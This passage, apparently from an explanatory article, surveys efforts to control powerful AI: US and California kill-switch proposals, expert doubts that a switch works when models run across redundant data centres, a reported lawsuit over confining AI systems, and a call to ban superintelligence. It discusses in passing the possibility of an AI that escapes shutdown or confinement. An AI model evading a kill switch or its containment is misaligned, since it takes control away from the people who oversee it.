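Politicians have concentrated on the off switch. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill in the Senate would leave control of the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and check regularly that it works. Experts cited by Stan doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and the company that made a model may not control all of them. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable.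 A court may therefore have to decide how securely a developer must confine its systems.

Other people would rather nobody built the machine. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio both signed. A ban would protect people even if no box could hold a superintelligence, but only if every country capable of building one obeyed the ban. The competition between nations that made Good despair in 1998 continues.
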